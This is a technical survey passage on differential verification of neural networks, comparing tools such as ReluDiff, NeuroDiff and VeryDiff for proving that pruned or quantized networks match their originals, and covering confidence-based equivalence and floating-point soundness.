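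### Deciding where to split the region

ReluDiff bounds each neuron's value between two linear expressions in the inputs. Unlike constant bounds, these expressions preserve the neuron's dependence on the inputs, but ReluDiff usually replaces them with constants if the neuron is unstable.

ReluDiff's first pass bounded the difference between −0.53 and 6.81 on the small network with rounded weights, for which a joined network gave −21.36 to 19.13. If a bound is too wide for the chosen ε, ReluDiff tests some inputs in the region for a counterexample. If it finds none, it cuts the region in two and runs the forward pass on each half.

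ReluDiff uses a backward pass to choose which input to cut. The pass works from the output towards the input and computes a range for each network's gradient, the rate at which the output changes with each input. An unstable ReLU may have a slope of 0 or 1, so the pass uses the range [0, 1] for its slope. ReluDiff then subtracts one gradient from the other, multiplies the result for each input by the width of that input's range, and cuts the input with the largest product.

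In an example from Paulsen and colleagues, x₁ has a range of width 1.5 and x₂ a range of width 1. The first network's gradient is 1.1 for x₁ and between −0.5 and 0 for x₂. ReluVal, which analyzes a single network, would score x₁ at 1.65 and x₂ at 0.5, and so split the range of x₁. But the gradients of the two networks differ by only 0.1 for x₁ and by as much as 1 for x₂, so splitting the range of x₂ tightens the bound on the difference more.

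The experiments covered 45 collision-avoidance networks, three digit classifiers and one network that recognises human activities from smartphone sensors. Each was compared with a copy whose weights were reduced from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers, which normally changes a weight by less than one part in a thousand. With 30 minutes per task, ReluDiff proved 745 of 842 claims. ReluVal proved 413 on the joined networks, and DeepPoly proved 322.

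The number of boxes explains much of the gap. Paulsen and colleagues checked one collision-avoidance region on 42 networks. ReluDiff needed about 66,000 boxes and 47 seconds, while ReluVal went through more than 66 million boxes in over six hours and still left eight networks unproved. ReluVal's boxes needed about 29 successive cuts on average, compared with 14 for ReluDiff's.

ReluDiff proved only 22 of 100 claims on the largest digit classifier, which has 1,024 neurons in each hidden layer. These claims let every pixel change by up to 3 grey levels, and most went unproved even though the two networks' weights barely differed. Splitting the input region helps little with 784 inputs, so a tool for image classifiers needs tighter bounds from each pass.

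### Keeping the link to the input

When ReluDiff replaces an expression with plain numbers at an unstable neuron, later layers can no longer use the fact that the difference depends on x. Paulsen and Wang (2020), in *NeuroDiff*, kept part of this dependence by bounding the difference with sloping lines. Suppose the difference before the ReLU is a linear expression Δ that ranges from p to q, with p below 0 and q above 0. If both neurons are unstable, the difference after the ReLU lies between 0 and Δ, so these two lines enclose it:

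```
upper line:   (Δ − p) · q / (q − p)
lower line:   (Δ − q) · (−p) / (q − p)
```

In the one-neuron example, Δ is 0.02x, p is −0.02 and q is 0.02. The lines are 0.01x + 0.01 and 0.01x − 0.01. Their overall range is still −0.02 to 0.02, but the gap between them at any x is 0.02, half the 0.04 between the flat limits. More importantly, the lines keep the term 0.01x, which a later layer can cancel against other terms in x.

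NeuroDiff also introduces new variables inside the network. Suppose the difference at an unstable neuron feeds two neurons in the next layer, and the output subtracts one of those neurons from the other. A verifier that uses only the bounds on this difference may take the upper bound on one path and the lower bound on the other. NeuroDiff can instead represent the difference by a new variable, say x₃, and carry x₃ through both paths, so that part of it cancels when the paths meet.

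Paulsen and Wang illustrate each version of the method with the same small network, which has two inputs between −2 and 2 and two hidden layers of two neurons each. They compare it with a copy whose weights are rounded to whole numbers.

| Method | Bound on the output difference |
|---|---|
| Each network bounded separately | −21.83 to 21.12 |
| ReluDiff | −3.11 to 2.56 |
| With sloping lines | −1.97 to 1.42 |
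| With sloping lines and a new variable | −1.65 to 1.18 |

New variables add computation because they enlarge the matrices that NeuroDiff multiplies at every layer. NeuroDiff also does not let one new variable refer to another, since it would then have to substitute expressions repeatedly. Adding a variable in a later layer therefore removes the references to earlier ones, which can then no longer cancel. NeuroDiff gives priority to unstable neurons in the earliest layers, where errors have the most layers in which to grow, and it limits the total number of new variables. To set that limit, it counts an unstable neuron in the second layer half as much as one in the first, and one in the third layer a third as much.

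The two improvements depend on each other. On the largest digit classifier, with every pixel free to change by up to 8 grey levels, Paulsen and Wang measured the average ε that a single pass could prove. An upgraded version of ReluDiff reached 3.80. Adding sloping lines alone lowered this to 2.39, adding new variables alone lowered it only to 3.77, and adding both lowered it to 1.30. New variables help only if their own limits are tight enough, and the sloping lines provide such limits.

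NeuroDiff could therefore handle tighter claims and wider regions. When ε was lowered from 0.05 to 0.01 on the largest group of collision-avoidance tasks, it proved 41 of 45 claims, while the upgraded ReluDiff proved 15. In another test, where 24 pixels of an image could take any value and the rest stayed fixed, NeuroDiff proved 99 of 100 claims and the upgraded ReluDiff proved one.

### Zonotopes with shared variables

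VeryDiff, which Teuber and colleagues presented at the TACAS 2025 conference, replaces the pairs of linear limits with zonotopes. A value in a zonotope has a form such as 3 + 2e₁ − 0.5e₂, where e₁ and e₂ each lie between −1 and 1. Its range is the centre, 3, plus or minus the sum of the absolute weights, 2.5, which gives 0.5 to 5.5. Multiplying a zonotope by a matrix and adding a vector gives another zonotope with no loss of accuracy.

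VeryDiff keeps one zonotope for the values of f, one for the values of g and one for their difference. It processes a box as follows:

1. It describes the box with one variable for each input that can change, gives this zonotope to both networks, and sets the difference to 0.
2. At each layer of weights, it updates the difference with the identity and then updates the zonotopes of f and g.
3. At each ReLU layer, it applies the usual approximation to f and g and updates the difference according to the nine cases.
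4. At the output, it computes the range of the difference for each score. If every range stays within ε, the claim holds on this box.
5. If not, and if it has found no counterexample, it halves the box along one input and starts again on each half.

The variables fall into four groups. The input variables appear in all three zonotopes. Each unstable ReLU in f adds a variable for its approximation error to the zonotopes of f and of the difference. Each unstable ReLU in g likewise adds a variable to the zonotopes of g and of the difference. The fourth group appears only in the difference zonotope and represents errors made in bounding the difference. A variable that appears in more than one zonotope has the same value in each, which preserves the relation between the networks.

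Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026) show in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* why sharing the input variables is not enough by itself. They compare a small network f with an identical copy. One hidden neuron computes max(0, x₁ − x₂), with both inputs between 0 and 1, so it is unstable. The neuron's zonotope contains the error term 0.5e in f and 0.5e′ in the copy. The two errors are equal for every input, but each network has its own error variable, so subtracting the zonotopes leaves 0.5e − 0.5e′, which can be anything from −1 to 1. The separate difference zonotope starts at 0 and stays at 0 through every update.

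Of the nine ReLU cases, VeryDiff handles six without adding a variable: the four where both neurons are stable and the two where one is off and the other is unstable. In the other three it adds one new variable to the difference. For two unstable neurons, with Δ again between p and q, the result is:

```
λ·(Δ − p) − μ + μ·e     with λ = q / (q − p) and μ = max(−p, q) / 2
```

The highest value of this expression is the upper line from NeuroDiff. The lower line must be parallel to it, because a zonotope can only add a fixed margin on both sides. If p and q have different sizes, this constraint makes the bound looser than NeuroDiff's.

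If one neuron is on and the other is unstable, VeryDiff starts from the exact expression in the table and approximates only the term max(0, −z) or max(0, −z′). For z between l and u, where l < 0 < u, this term lies between −λz and −λz + λu, with λ now equal to −l/(u − l). If z runs from −0.1 to 10, the margin λu is only about 0.1, so a neuron that is almost always on adds very little error.

In the one-neuron example, the difference after the first ReLU becomes 0.01x + 0.01e. At the second layer, the zonotopes give a bound of −0.0645 to 0.089, slightly worse than the −0.04 to 0.089 from plain ranges, because the zonotope for max(0, 0.98x) extends down to −0.49 even though the neuron's output is never negative. Zonotopes do better when a later neuron combines differences that share a term. For example, if it subtracts one difference of 0.01x + 0.01e from another of 0.01x + 0.01e′, the x terms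 cancel and leave a range of −0.02 to 0.02, while plain ranges would give −0.04 to 0.04.

VeryDiff chooses where to cut a box by estimating how strongly each input affects the output zonotopes of f and g. An input can affect them directly, through its own weight in the zonotope, or indirectly, by making ReLUs unstable. The program therefore records, for each error variable, how much each input contributed to the neuron that produced that variable. This rule uses the influence on each network separately, whereas ReluDiff used the difference of their gradients. Teuber and colleagues leave a closer comparison of such rules to future work.

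### Results on pruned networks

Teuber and colleagues compared VeryDiff with other tools on ε-equivalence between networks and their pruned copies. The collision-avoidance benchmark has 306 queries, each consisting of a pair of networks and an input region. The copies lack 5 to 30 percent of the neurons, and ε is 0.05. The digit benchmark has 701 queries about one classifier with two hidden layers of 100 neurons and a copy that lacks 5 percent of them. For these queries, ε is 1.0. The researchers dropped queries in which the midpoint of the region was a counterexample. Every tool had two minutes per query on a single processor thread.

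| Tool | Collision avoidance: proved | Collision avoidance: counterexamples | Digits: proved | Digits: counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeryDiff | 150 | 153 | 352 | 62 |
| α,β-CROWN | 121 | 150 | 175 | 110 |
| Marabou | 110 | 109 | 10 | 24 |
| NNEquiv | 37 | 142 | 0 | 103 |
| MILPEquiv | 16 | 3 | no full run | no full run |

VeryDiff settled all but three of the collision-avoidance queries. Of the digit queries, it settled 414 and left 287 open, while α,β-CROWN settled 285. Teuber and colleagues stopped MILPEquiv after 400 digit queries, of which it had proved 7, because it kept running out of time. Marabou returned false counterexamples on 13 queries, which the researchers reported to its developers as a possible bug.

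The hardware somewhat favoured VeryDiff, because α,β-CROWN had to run without a graphics processor. On queries that both tools solved, VeryDiff was typically 15 times faster for collision avoidance and 517 times faster for digits. The second figure probably exaggerates the difference, since α,β-CROWN's settings for digits reserve 80 percent of its time for refining the bounds on individual neurons. The number of queries each tool solved is a better basis for comparison than these speedups.

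VeryDiff found fewer counterexamples than α,β-CROWN on the digit networks, 62 against 110. Teuber and colleagues attribute this to the attacks that α,β-CROWN runs first, which search directly for counterexamples. NNEquiv, which proved nothing on these networks, also found more counterexamples than VeryDiff. The weakness seems easy to fix, because an attack can run before any differential verifier without changing how the verifier computes its bounds.

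The researchers also ran VeryDiff without tracking the difference, so that it just subtracted the two networks' zonotopes. The number of proofs fell from 352 to 23 on the digits, but only from 150 to 149 on collision avoidance. On the collision avoidance queries that both versions solved, the one without tracking was typically slightly faster. Tracking therefore can't explain VeryDiff's lead over α,β-CROWN on collision avoidance, which probably comes from how quickly it can process many small boxes. With only five inputs, splitting soon makes even crude bounds tight, so tracking the difference matters more for networks with many inputs.

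For a harder benchmark, the researchers pruned 21 or 51 percent of the weights from digit classifiers and then retrained the networks, which could also change the remaining weights. Of 3,200 queries, VeryDiff proved 484 with tracking and 106 without it. Tracking therefore still helps after retraining, but three quarters of the queries remained unsettled.

NeuroDiff needed a separate comparison because its program checks only one output score, usually the one for the predicted label. On this weaker property, VeryDiff proved 169 of 338 collision-avoidance queries and NeuroDiff proved 121. On 1,089 digit queries, VeryDiff proved 457 and NeuroDiff proved 410. VeryDiff's lead over NeuroDiff on the digits is much smaller than its lead over α,β-CROWN, which suggests that most of the benefit there comes from tracking the difference between the networks and less from using zonotopes.

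### Where the bounds become loose

The method assumes that the neurons of the two networks correspond to each other. The networks need the same number of layers, but a layer can be narrower in one than in the other. Paulsen and Wang point out that setting all incoming weights of a neuron to 0 has the same effect as removing it, and Li and colleagues fill the gaps in pruned networks with neurons that always return 0. The identity then applies, but where a neuron is missing, the difference equals the whole value of the corresponding neuron in f. If that neuron can return anything from 0 to 3, a difference of up to 3 enters the next layer.

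The bound also depends on the order of the neurons. Shuffling the neurons in a hidden layer of g leaves the function unchanged, but A − A′ may then contain numbers as large as the weights themselves, and the bound becomes about as loose as if we had analyzed the networks separately. If we know the shuffle, we can undo it first. Two networks that learned the same task from different random starting weights generally have no clear one-to-one match between their neurons, so differential verification helps little in that case.

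Even with a perfect pairing, the advantage shrinks as the weights move apart. Teuber and colleagues measured this by checking delta-top-1 equivalence on small networks that classify rice grains. When the absolute changes in all the weights added up to less than 20, tracking the difference typically made VeryDiff more than 100 times faster. The gains were much smaller when the total exceeded 100. Heavier pruning, pruning in more layers and longer retraining all increase the total.

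Differences are harder to bound in deeper networks because each layer multiplies the errors of the layers before it. With plain ranges, the bound on a difference can grow at each layer by a factor as large as the sum of the absolute weights entering a neuron. If that sum is 5, an error of 0.001 can grow to about 16 after six layers. The true difference usually grows far less, since positive and negative terms partly cancel. Linear expressions and zonotopes capture some of this cancellation, but each unstable ReLU adds an error that is treated as independent. In the tests by Teuber and colleagues, networks with four hidden layers benefited less from tracking than networks with two. They suggest making networks that will need verification wider instead of deeper.

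Splitting the region can tighten loose bounds, but VeryDiff only cuts boxes along the input axes, so some neurons may remain unstable over some boxes after any number of cuts. Teuber and colleagues therefore do not guarantee completeness. They suggest building difference tracking into general verifiers such as Marabou, which can also split neurons.

Recurrent networks read a sequence one item at a time and feed part of their output back into themselves, so a difference between two networks at one step becomes part of the input to the next. Sara Mohammadinejad, Brandon Paulsen and colleagues extended differential verification to these networks in 2020 with a tool called DiffRNN. The common LSTM design uses smooth S-shaped functions in place of ReLU and also multiplies neuron values together. The difference between two products can be split as it is for a layer of weights, since p·q − p′·q′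 equals p·(q − q′) + (p − p′)·q′, but here both factors depend on the input. DiffRNN computes linear bounds for these curved functions by numerical optimisation, then uses an SMT solver to confirm that the bounds are sound. A proof covers sequences of a fixed length, and errors have more steps to grow in longer sequences.

### Newer ways to bound a difference

Several tools from 2026 apply the same rules to one network with two slightly different inputs. They aim to prove global robustness, meaning that nearby inputs anywhere in a large region never produce very different outputs. Here A − A′ is always 0, but the difference no longer starts at 0.

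Athavale and colleagues found that the starting zonotopes must be chosen carefully. Take two inputs between 0 and 1 that may differ by up to 0.1. If both use the same variables, the verifier covers only pairs of equal inputs, which makes the proof unsound. If they use entirely separate variables, the bounds become very loose. Athavale and colleagues write the two inputs as 0.5 + 0.45e₁ + 0.05e₂ and 0.5 + 0.45e₁ + 0.05e₃, so that the difference is 0.05e₂ − 0.05e₃. This covers exactly the allowed pairs, which they proved and checked in Isabelle, a proof assistant. Their tool, TwoSafe, builds on the code of VeryDiff and handles a network with 500 ReLU neurons, whereas the previous method for the same kind of property handled up to 15.

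*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents SABRE, a verifier that takes a pair of neurons with values z and z′ before the ReLU and treats the cases z > z′ and z < z′ separately, instead of splitting on whether one neuron is on or off. If the difference before the ReLU runs from −0.02 to 0.02, plotting the possible differences after the ReLU against those before it gives two triangles, one for each sign. Without a split, the sloping lines that bound these differences enclose twice the triangles' combined area, and splitting at zero removes the excess. Each triangle still contains a range of values, so SABRE remains incomplete. On 817 problems, it solved more than tools that split individual neurons. Fukuda and colleagues tested it only on global robustness, which compares two copies of the same network. The argument about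 the triangles doesn't depend on the copies having the same weights, so it should carry over to pairs of different networks.

Li and colleagues combine difference tracking with their weaker claim that the outputs stay close on a given fraction of the region. They compute linear lower and upper limits on the difference, then apply Bernstein's inequality, which bounds how likely a random sum is to fall far from its average. In their one-dimensional example, x is uniform between −1 and 1, the difference lies between 0.09x − 0.45 and 0.03x + 0.40, and the claim is that its size is at most 0.5. Their method guarantees this for 23.6 percent of inputs, compared with 13.9 percent for an older inequality that does not account for how little the difference varies. But the same two limits show directly that the claim holds whenever x is at least −0.556, which is about 78 percent of inputs. Bernstein's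 inequality is useful when there are many input variables and this direct calculation is impractical, but its guarantee can be much weaker, as it is here.

### Reusing a proof after an update

Engineers often have to verify a network again after they compress or retrain it, but a bound on the difference between the two versions can make this unnecessary. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) uses such a bound to verify a small pruned network and apply the result to the original. If no score differs by more than τ between the two networks, a lead of more than 2τ guarantees the same label, as with epsilon-equivalence. So if the correct label leads by more than 2τ throughout a region in the pruned network, the original is robust there too. If the lead falls to −2τ or below anywhere in the region, neither network is robust there.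 If the smallest lead is between these two thresholds, the bound cannot determine whether the original is robust.

This approach calculates τ from a formula based on the fact that a ReLU layer can enlarge a difference by at most a factor of the largest sum of absolute weights entering any of its neurons. The formula takes little compute, but it multiplies these sums across layers, which is the depth problem in its simplest form. If τ becomes larger than the typical lead, no results transfer. A differential verifier could find a smaller τ for a particular region, but it would take more compute.

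Other methods reuse parts of the old proof and check them against the new weights. A branch-and-bound proof records the splits that worked, so a verifier can start with those splits instead of searching for them again. A solver can also reuse the contradictory sets of on/off choices it recorded (unsatisfiable cores), if they are still contradictory in the updated network. Examples include *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) and the earlier *Proof Transfer for Fast Certification of Multiple Approximate Neural Networks*. These methods prove that the new network has a particular property, such as robustness, without having to show that it matches the old network everywhere in the region.

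How much of a proof can be reused depends on how the network was compressed. *MUC-G4* (2025) tests unsatisfiable cores from an original network on its compressed versions. A relatively large share of the cores carried over to quantized networks, which suggests that rounding the weights leaves most on/off patterns intact. Fewer were useful for pruned networks, where the search required more computation. The tool was also slow overall, partly because it used a conventional linear-programming solver to isolate the effect of reuse. A faster verifier could replace that solver.

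## Proving that two classifiers choose the same label

A differential verifier can prove ε-equivalence by computing the largest possible difference in each score between the two networks. ε-equivalence guarantees matching labels only where f's top score leads every other score by at least 2ε. Where the lead is smaller, the verifier has to check whether the order of the scores can change.

### A linear program for each pair of labels

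To look for such changes, Teuber and colleagues take two different labels, k and j, and compute how far g can prefer j on inputs where f prefers k. VeryDiff's zonotopes for the scores of f, the scores of g and their difference, Δ, consist of linear expressions, so the calculation is a linear program:

```
maximise     g_j − g_k
subject to   f_k ≥ f_l + t     for every label l other than k
             f = g + Δ
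             every variable lies between −1 and 1
```

Here f_k is the score that f gives to label k, and t is 0 for ordinary top-1 equivalence. The first constraint keeps only the points where k has the highest score in f. The second excludes combinations in which the scores of f and g differ by more than the difference zonotope allows. If the maximum is 0 or less, g never gives j a higher score than k wherever f chooses k. If every ordered pair of labels passes this check, the networks are top-1 equivalent on the box, apart from ties.

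With n labels there are n(n − 1) ordered pairs, and each pair needs one program. Two labels need 2 programs, the five types of particle jet need 20, and the ten digits need 90. A language model that picks its next token from a vocabulary of 50,000 would need about 2.5 billion. Programs with the same k have the same constraints, so a solver can start each one from the solution to the previous one.

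A positive maximum does not prove that the labels differ, because the zonotopes include scores that the networks cannot produce. VeryDiff therefore runs both networks on the input where the program reached its maximum. If they choose different labels, it has found a counterexample. Otherwise it splits the box, as it does for epsilon-equivalence.

NNEquiv (Teuber et al., 2021) uses similar programs on the linear pieces of the two networks. It divides each piece according to the label that f chooses, then computes the largest lead that any other label can have over it in g. The scores are exact on each piece, so a positive maximum always comes from a real counterexample. The drawback is that there may be a large number of pieces to check.

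### Why tight difference bounds do not help

Tracking the difference between the networks raised the number of epsilon-equivalence proofs on pruned digit classifiers from 23 to 352. Teuber and colleagues expected it to help with labels too, but it made VeryDiff slightly worse:

| Digit classifiers | Queries | Proved with tracking | Proved without | Counterexamples with tracking | Counterexamples without |
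|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruned | 1,199 | 885 | 895 | 53 | 74 |
| Pruned and retrained | 2,400 | 1,401 | 1,433 | 131 | 152 |

On queries that both versions solved, the one with tracking typically ran at about 0.8 times the speed of the other.

Suppose the networks have two labels, and let a network's lead be its first score minus its second. The network chooses label 1 if its lead is positive and label 2 if it is negative. If VeryDiff has shown that no score differs by more than 0.1 between the networks, their leads can differ by up to 0.2. When f's lead is 0, g's lead could be −0.2, so the linear program returns 0.2 and the proof fails. With a difference bound 100 times tighter, the proof would still fail, because the program would return 0.002, which is positive.

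A bound that limits the difference between f and g in only one direction does not prove that they choose the same label. If label 1's lead over label 2 is never smaller in g than in f, then g chooses label 1 wherever f does, but g may also choose label 1 where f chooses label 2.

Top-1 equivalence is often false near a tie between labels. Suppose the input x is a single number between 0 and 1, and label 1 leads label 2 by x − 0.5 in f and by x − 0.501 in g. These leads differ by only 0.001, but f chooses label 1 and g chooses label 2 for every x between 0.5 and 0.501. No verifier can prove top-1 equivalence on a region that contains any of these inputs.

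A difference bound can still be useful on a box where f scores one label well above the others. If f's lead is at least 1 throughout the box, the bound implies that g's lead is at least 0.8. However, similar networks tend to have similar bounds, so g's own zonotope will usually be enough to prove that its lead is positive, and the difference bound adds little. Teuber and colleagues attribute the slowdown to the time VeryDiff spends computing difference bounds instead of splitting the box. They argue that the limitation applies to differential verification whatever kind of bound a tool uses.

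### From confidence to a gap between scores

The difference bound becomes useful if f has to meet a stricter condition than g. Suppose the claim covers only inputs where f's lead is at least 0.6. If the leads differ by at most 0.2, g's lead is at least 0.4 on all these inputs, and the labels match. The 0.6 threshold is arbitrary, so Teuber and colleagues base the condition on f's confidence instead. Their delta-top-1 equivalence requires the same label only where f's confidence is at least δ.

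The linear program cannot contain softmax, because softmax uses exponentials. But high confidence implies a gap between scores, and a gap is a linear condition. Let z₁, …, zₙ be the scores of f, and suppose its confidence in label k is at least δ, where δ is at least 0.5 and less than 1. For any other label j:

```
e^(z_k) ≥ δ · (e^(z_1) + … + e^(z_n))
(1 − δ) · e^(z_k) ≥ δ · (the sum of e^(z_l) over all l other than k)
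(1 − δ) · e^(z_k) ≥ δ · e^(z_j)
z_k − z_j ≥ ln(δ / (1 − δ))
```

The first line is the definition of confidence, and the second moves all the terms with z_k to the left. The third line drops every term on the right except the one for j, which is valid because the dropped terms are all positive. Dividing and taking logarithms gives the last line. For δ = 0.9, the ratio is 9 and its logarithm is about 2.2, so the score for label k must exceed every other label's score by at least that much.

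VeryDiff can therefore reuse the same linear program with t = ln(δ / (1 − δ)). If no score differs by more than 0.1, a lead of 2.2 in f leaves a lead of at least 2.0 in g. In general, a gap of t absorbs a difference of up to t/2 in every score:

| δ | Gap t | Largest difference per score that the gap absorbs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 1.10 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 2.30 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 3.45 |
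| 0.9999999 | 16.12 | 8.06 |

At δ = 0.5, the gap is zero and the linear program is the same as for plain top-1 equivalence. At δ = 0.9, the gap is large enough to allow for a difference of 1.0, the value of ε in the tests on digit classifiers. The 352 proofs of epsilon-equivalence therefore also prove delta-top-1 equivalence for δ = 0.9 on the same regions. The linear program can sometimes prove more than the table shows, because the differences in two scores may depend on shared variables whose effects partly cancel.

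The gap condition and the confidence condition cover exactly the same inputs when there are two labels, but with more labels the gap condition also includes some inputs with confidence below δ, because the third line of the derivation dropped the other labels. For example, the scores (2.2, 0, 0, 0, 0) have the gap required for δ = 0.9, but the confidence is about 0.69. The program therefore checks more inputs than it has to. Its proofs are still valid, but a counterexample may be an input that the claim does not cover.

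### An earlier approximation of softmax

Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, had already used confidence to make claims about large input regions provable. They studied a single network and required that inputs close to a confidently classified input get the same label. Their method uses the verifier Marabou, which requires piecewise-linear functions, so they had to approximate softmax.

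They did this in two steps. The confidence in label k equals S(z_k − m), where S(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, and m is the logarithm of the sum of e^(z_j) over the other labels. Because m lies between the largest other score and that score plus ln(n − 1), they replaced m with the upper limit to get a lower bound on the confidence. They then replaced the sigmoid with 35 straight segments.

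The error of this method depends on the number of labels and is the same for every threshold. For n labels, ignoring the small error from the segments, it can be as large as (n − 2)/(√(n − 1) + 1)², which is 0 for two labels, 0.17 for three, 0.33 for five and 0.5 for ten. To certify a network with three labels at a confidence of 0.9, the verifier has to run the check at a confidence of about 0.73.

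In one test, Athavale and colleagues examined a three-label network trained on data about criminal defendants. They proved that altering a defendant's recorded ethnicity never changes the label if the network's confidence is above 0.999, and they found a counterexample with a confidence of 0.969. Between these two values, the approximation was too coarse to determine whether the label could change.

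The gap condition is simpler, and its error shrinks as δ approaches 1. For five labels, the error is at most 0.21 at δ = 0.9 and 0.03 at δ = 0.99, compared with 0.33 for the earlier method at any threshold. Teuber and colleagues prove that the gap condition's error never exceeds the earlier method's.

Some kinds of network avoid the approximation. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025) covers networks that output bits, with one block for each label. The confidence in a label is the fraction of all the 1s in the output that are in its block, which a logical formula can express exactly. Someone designing a new classifier could use such a network, but this does not help with an existing ReLU network.

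### Particle jets at the Large Hadron Collider

Teuber and colleagues tested delta-top-1 equivalence on their particle-jet classifiers. Three of the four original networks have two hidden layers, with 20, 40 and 80 neurons per layer respectively, and the fourth has four hidden layers of 20. They made ten copies of each network by combining five levels of pruning with two lengths of retraining, and paired each copy with its original, for 40 pairs in total.

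The researchers had normalised the 16 inputs, so each is naturally measured in standard deviations. They used boxes in which every input could vary by up to 0.1, 0.5, 1, 2 or 3 standard deviations from its average. If the inputs were independent and normally distributed, the largest box would contain about 96 percent of all jets, and the one-standard-deviation box only about 0.2 percent. These figures are only a rough guide, because real measurements of a jet are unlikely to be independent.

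With eight confidence thresholds, from 0.5 to 0.9999999, there were 1,600 queries, and each tool had ten minutes per query. At least 1,427 of the queries have counterexamples. In 17 of the 40 pairs, the copy was a much worse classifier than the original, with accuracy below 57 percent instead of about 75 percent. Those pairs account for only 680 queries, so at least 747 of the queries with counterexamples involve copies whose accuracy was within about one percentage point of the original's. This again shows that similar accuracy is weak evidence of equivalence.

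That left 173 queries that might be provable. VeryDiff proved 77 and α,β-CROWN proved 18. On the queries that both proved, VeryDiff was faster by a median factor of about 324. α,β-CROWN gave a guarantee at some threshold for 10 of the 40 copies. VeryDiff's threshold was lower, and so more useful, for seven of these and the same for the other three. α,β-CROWN also needed an extra layer with 25 outputs to express the conditions on the score gaps.

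Difference tracking explains only a small part of this lead. VeryDiff proved 77 queries with it and 73 without it, and 70 of these were the same. The seven queries proved only with tracking had thresholds between 0.9 and 0.9999, while the three proved only without it all had a threshold of 0.9999999. The rest of the lead must come from other parts of VeryDiff's design, as in the collision-avoidance tests.

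Tracking made a bigger difference to speed, with gains of up to 677 times at δ = 0.99. For one copy with 10 percent of its neurons pruned, VeryDiff with tracking proved equivalence at δ = 0.9 in five minutes. Without tracking, it had covered 19 percent of the box after ten minutes, despite making four times as many splits.

The gains shrank as δ approached 1. The claim then covers fewer inputs, and a gap of 16 is large enough that even the loose difference bounds obtained by bounding the networks separately can suffice. As δ approaches 0.5, the property becomes plain top-1 equivalence, where tracking does not help. Teuber and colleagues suspect that tracking is most useful for δ between 0.5 and 0.9, which is also where a guarantee would be most valuable.

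The approximation of softmax caused few problems. VeryDiff at first found a false counterexample on 62 queries, but it found a real one on 52 of these when it kept searching. The rice classifiers have only two labels, so the gap condition is exact for them. Tracking raised the number of proofs from 200 to 236 on 640 queries about copies that the researchers had only pruned. It helped less on 1,152 queries about copies that they had also retrained, where both versions proved 339 and tracking added eight.

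### What the guarantee leaves out

A delta-top-1 proof does not constrain g where f's confidence is below δ. If f gives a jet the scores (0.1, 0, 0, 0, 0), g may choose any label with any confidence. Raising δ makes a claim easier to prove partly because the claim then covers fewer inputs. At δ = 0.9999999, it covers only inputs where f's confidence in all the other labels combined is at most one in ten million, and Teuber and colleagues call the result "an extremely limited guarantee". If f never reaches the threshold anywhere in the box, the claim is true even if g returns the same label for every input.

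Athavale and colleagues discussed this problem in 2024 and pointed to calibration as the remedy. A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, when its confidence is 0.9, it is right about 90 percent of the time. An accurate network with low confidence is poorly calibrated, and methods exist to correct this.

However, calibration cannot give a mediocre classifier high average confidence. The original jet classifiers are right about 75 percent of the time, so their average confidence would also be about 0.75 if they were well calibrated. Because confidence in the top of five labels is never below 0.2, an average of 0.75 means that at least a fifth of jets would have a confidence below 0.9 and fall outside the claim at that threshold. Engineers can estimate the actual share by running f on test data and counting the inputs whose confidence is below δ.

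Teuber and colleagues reply that the reference network f is already trusted, including its confidence, so the proof only has to show that g can take its place. This is reasonable if the validation of f covered its confidence as well as its labels. But once g has replaced f, only g runs, so a user cannot see whether f would have been confident about a particular input. Swapping the two networks in the linear program would address this. The proof would then show that f agrees with g wherever g's confidence is at least δ, and the user could check g's confidence from its output.

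In 2026, Athavale and colleagues proposed a weaker, symmetric condition for the robustness of a single network. It forbids different labels for two nearby inputs only if the network is confident about both, because a system can pass uncertain cases to a person. The same idea would work for two networks. They would violate the condition only if one label led the other by at least t in f and trailed it by at least t in g, a difference of at least 2t, or about 4.4 at δ = 0.9. This would be easier to prove than delta-top-1 equivalence. But it would allow g to replace a confident answer from f with a different, uncertain one, so it only suits systems that do not act on uncertain answers.

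## Rounding, quantized weights and the function that actually runs

The proofs so far compare functions on the real numbers. A chip stores only a limited number of digits for each value and rounds after almost every operation, so the function it computes differs slightly from the formula. A proof about two formulas may therefore not hold for the programs that implement them.

### Why the order of addition matters

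A floating-point number has a sign, a fixed number of significant digits, and an exponent that sets its scale. The common 64-bit format has 53 significant binary digits. It can represent every whole number up to 2⁵³ (about 9 quadrillion), but just above that only the even ones. The number 2⁵³ + 1 does not exist in this format, so the computer rounds it to 2⁵³. Szász (2026), in *On the Challenges of Sound Verification of Neural Networks*, uses this to show that the order of addition can change a sum:

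| Order | Result in 64-bit arithmetic | Interval bounds |
|---|---|---|
| (2⁵³ + 1) + 1 | 2⁵³ | 2⁵³ to 2⁵³ + 4 |
| (1 + 1) + 2⁵³ | 2⁵³ + 2 | exactly 2⁵³ + 2 |

In the first order, each 1 is too small to change the total, but in the second, the 1s are added together first, and their sum of 2 is large enough to change it. Order can also matter when the numbers are small. In 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) give different results.

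Every neuron adds up many products. A single processor core may add them from left to right, while a graphics processor adds several groups in parallel and then combines the subtotals. The order depends on the hardware, the software library and the number of inputs processed at once, and on some systems it changes from run to run. Because the computer rounds as it adds, one set of weights can compute several slightly different functions. Reordering the neurons in a layer has no effect in real arithmetic, but it changes the order in which the next layer adds their values, so the outputs of the two versions may differ in their last digits.

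### Attacks on verifiers

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) found inputs that fooled networks that two verifiers would certify as robust. The proofs assumed exact real arithmetic, and the inputs exploited the small difference between that and the floating-point arithmetic of the running programs. In 2021, Zombori and colleagues built a network that caused numerical errors in the verifier's own mixed-integer solver, so the verifier missed a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that a particular trigger switches on.

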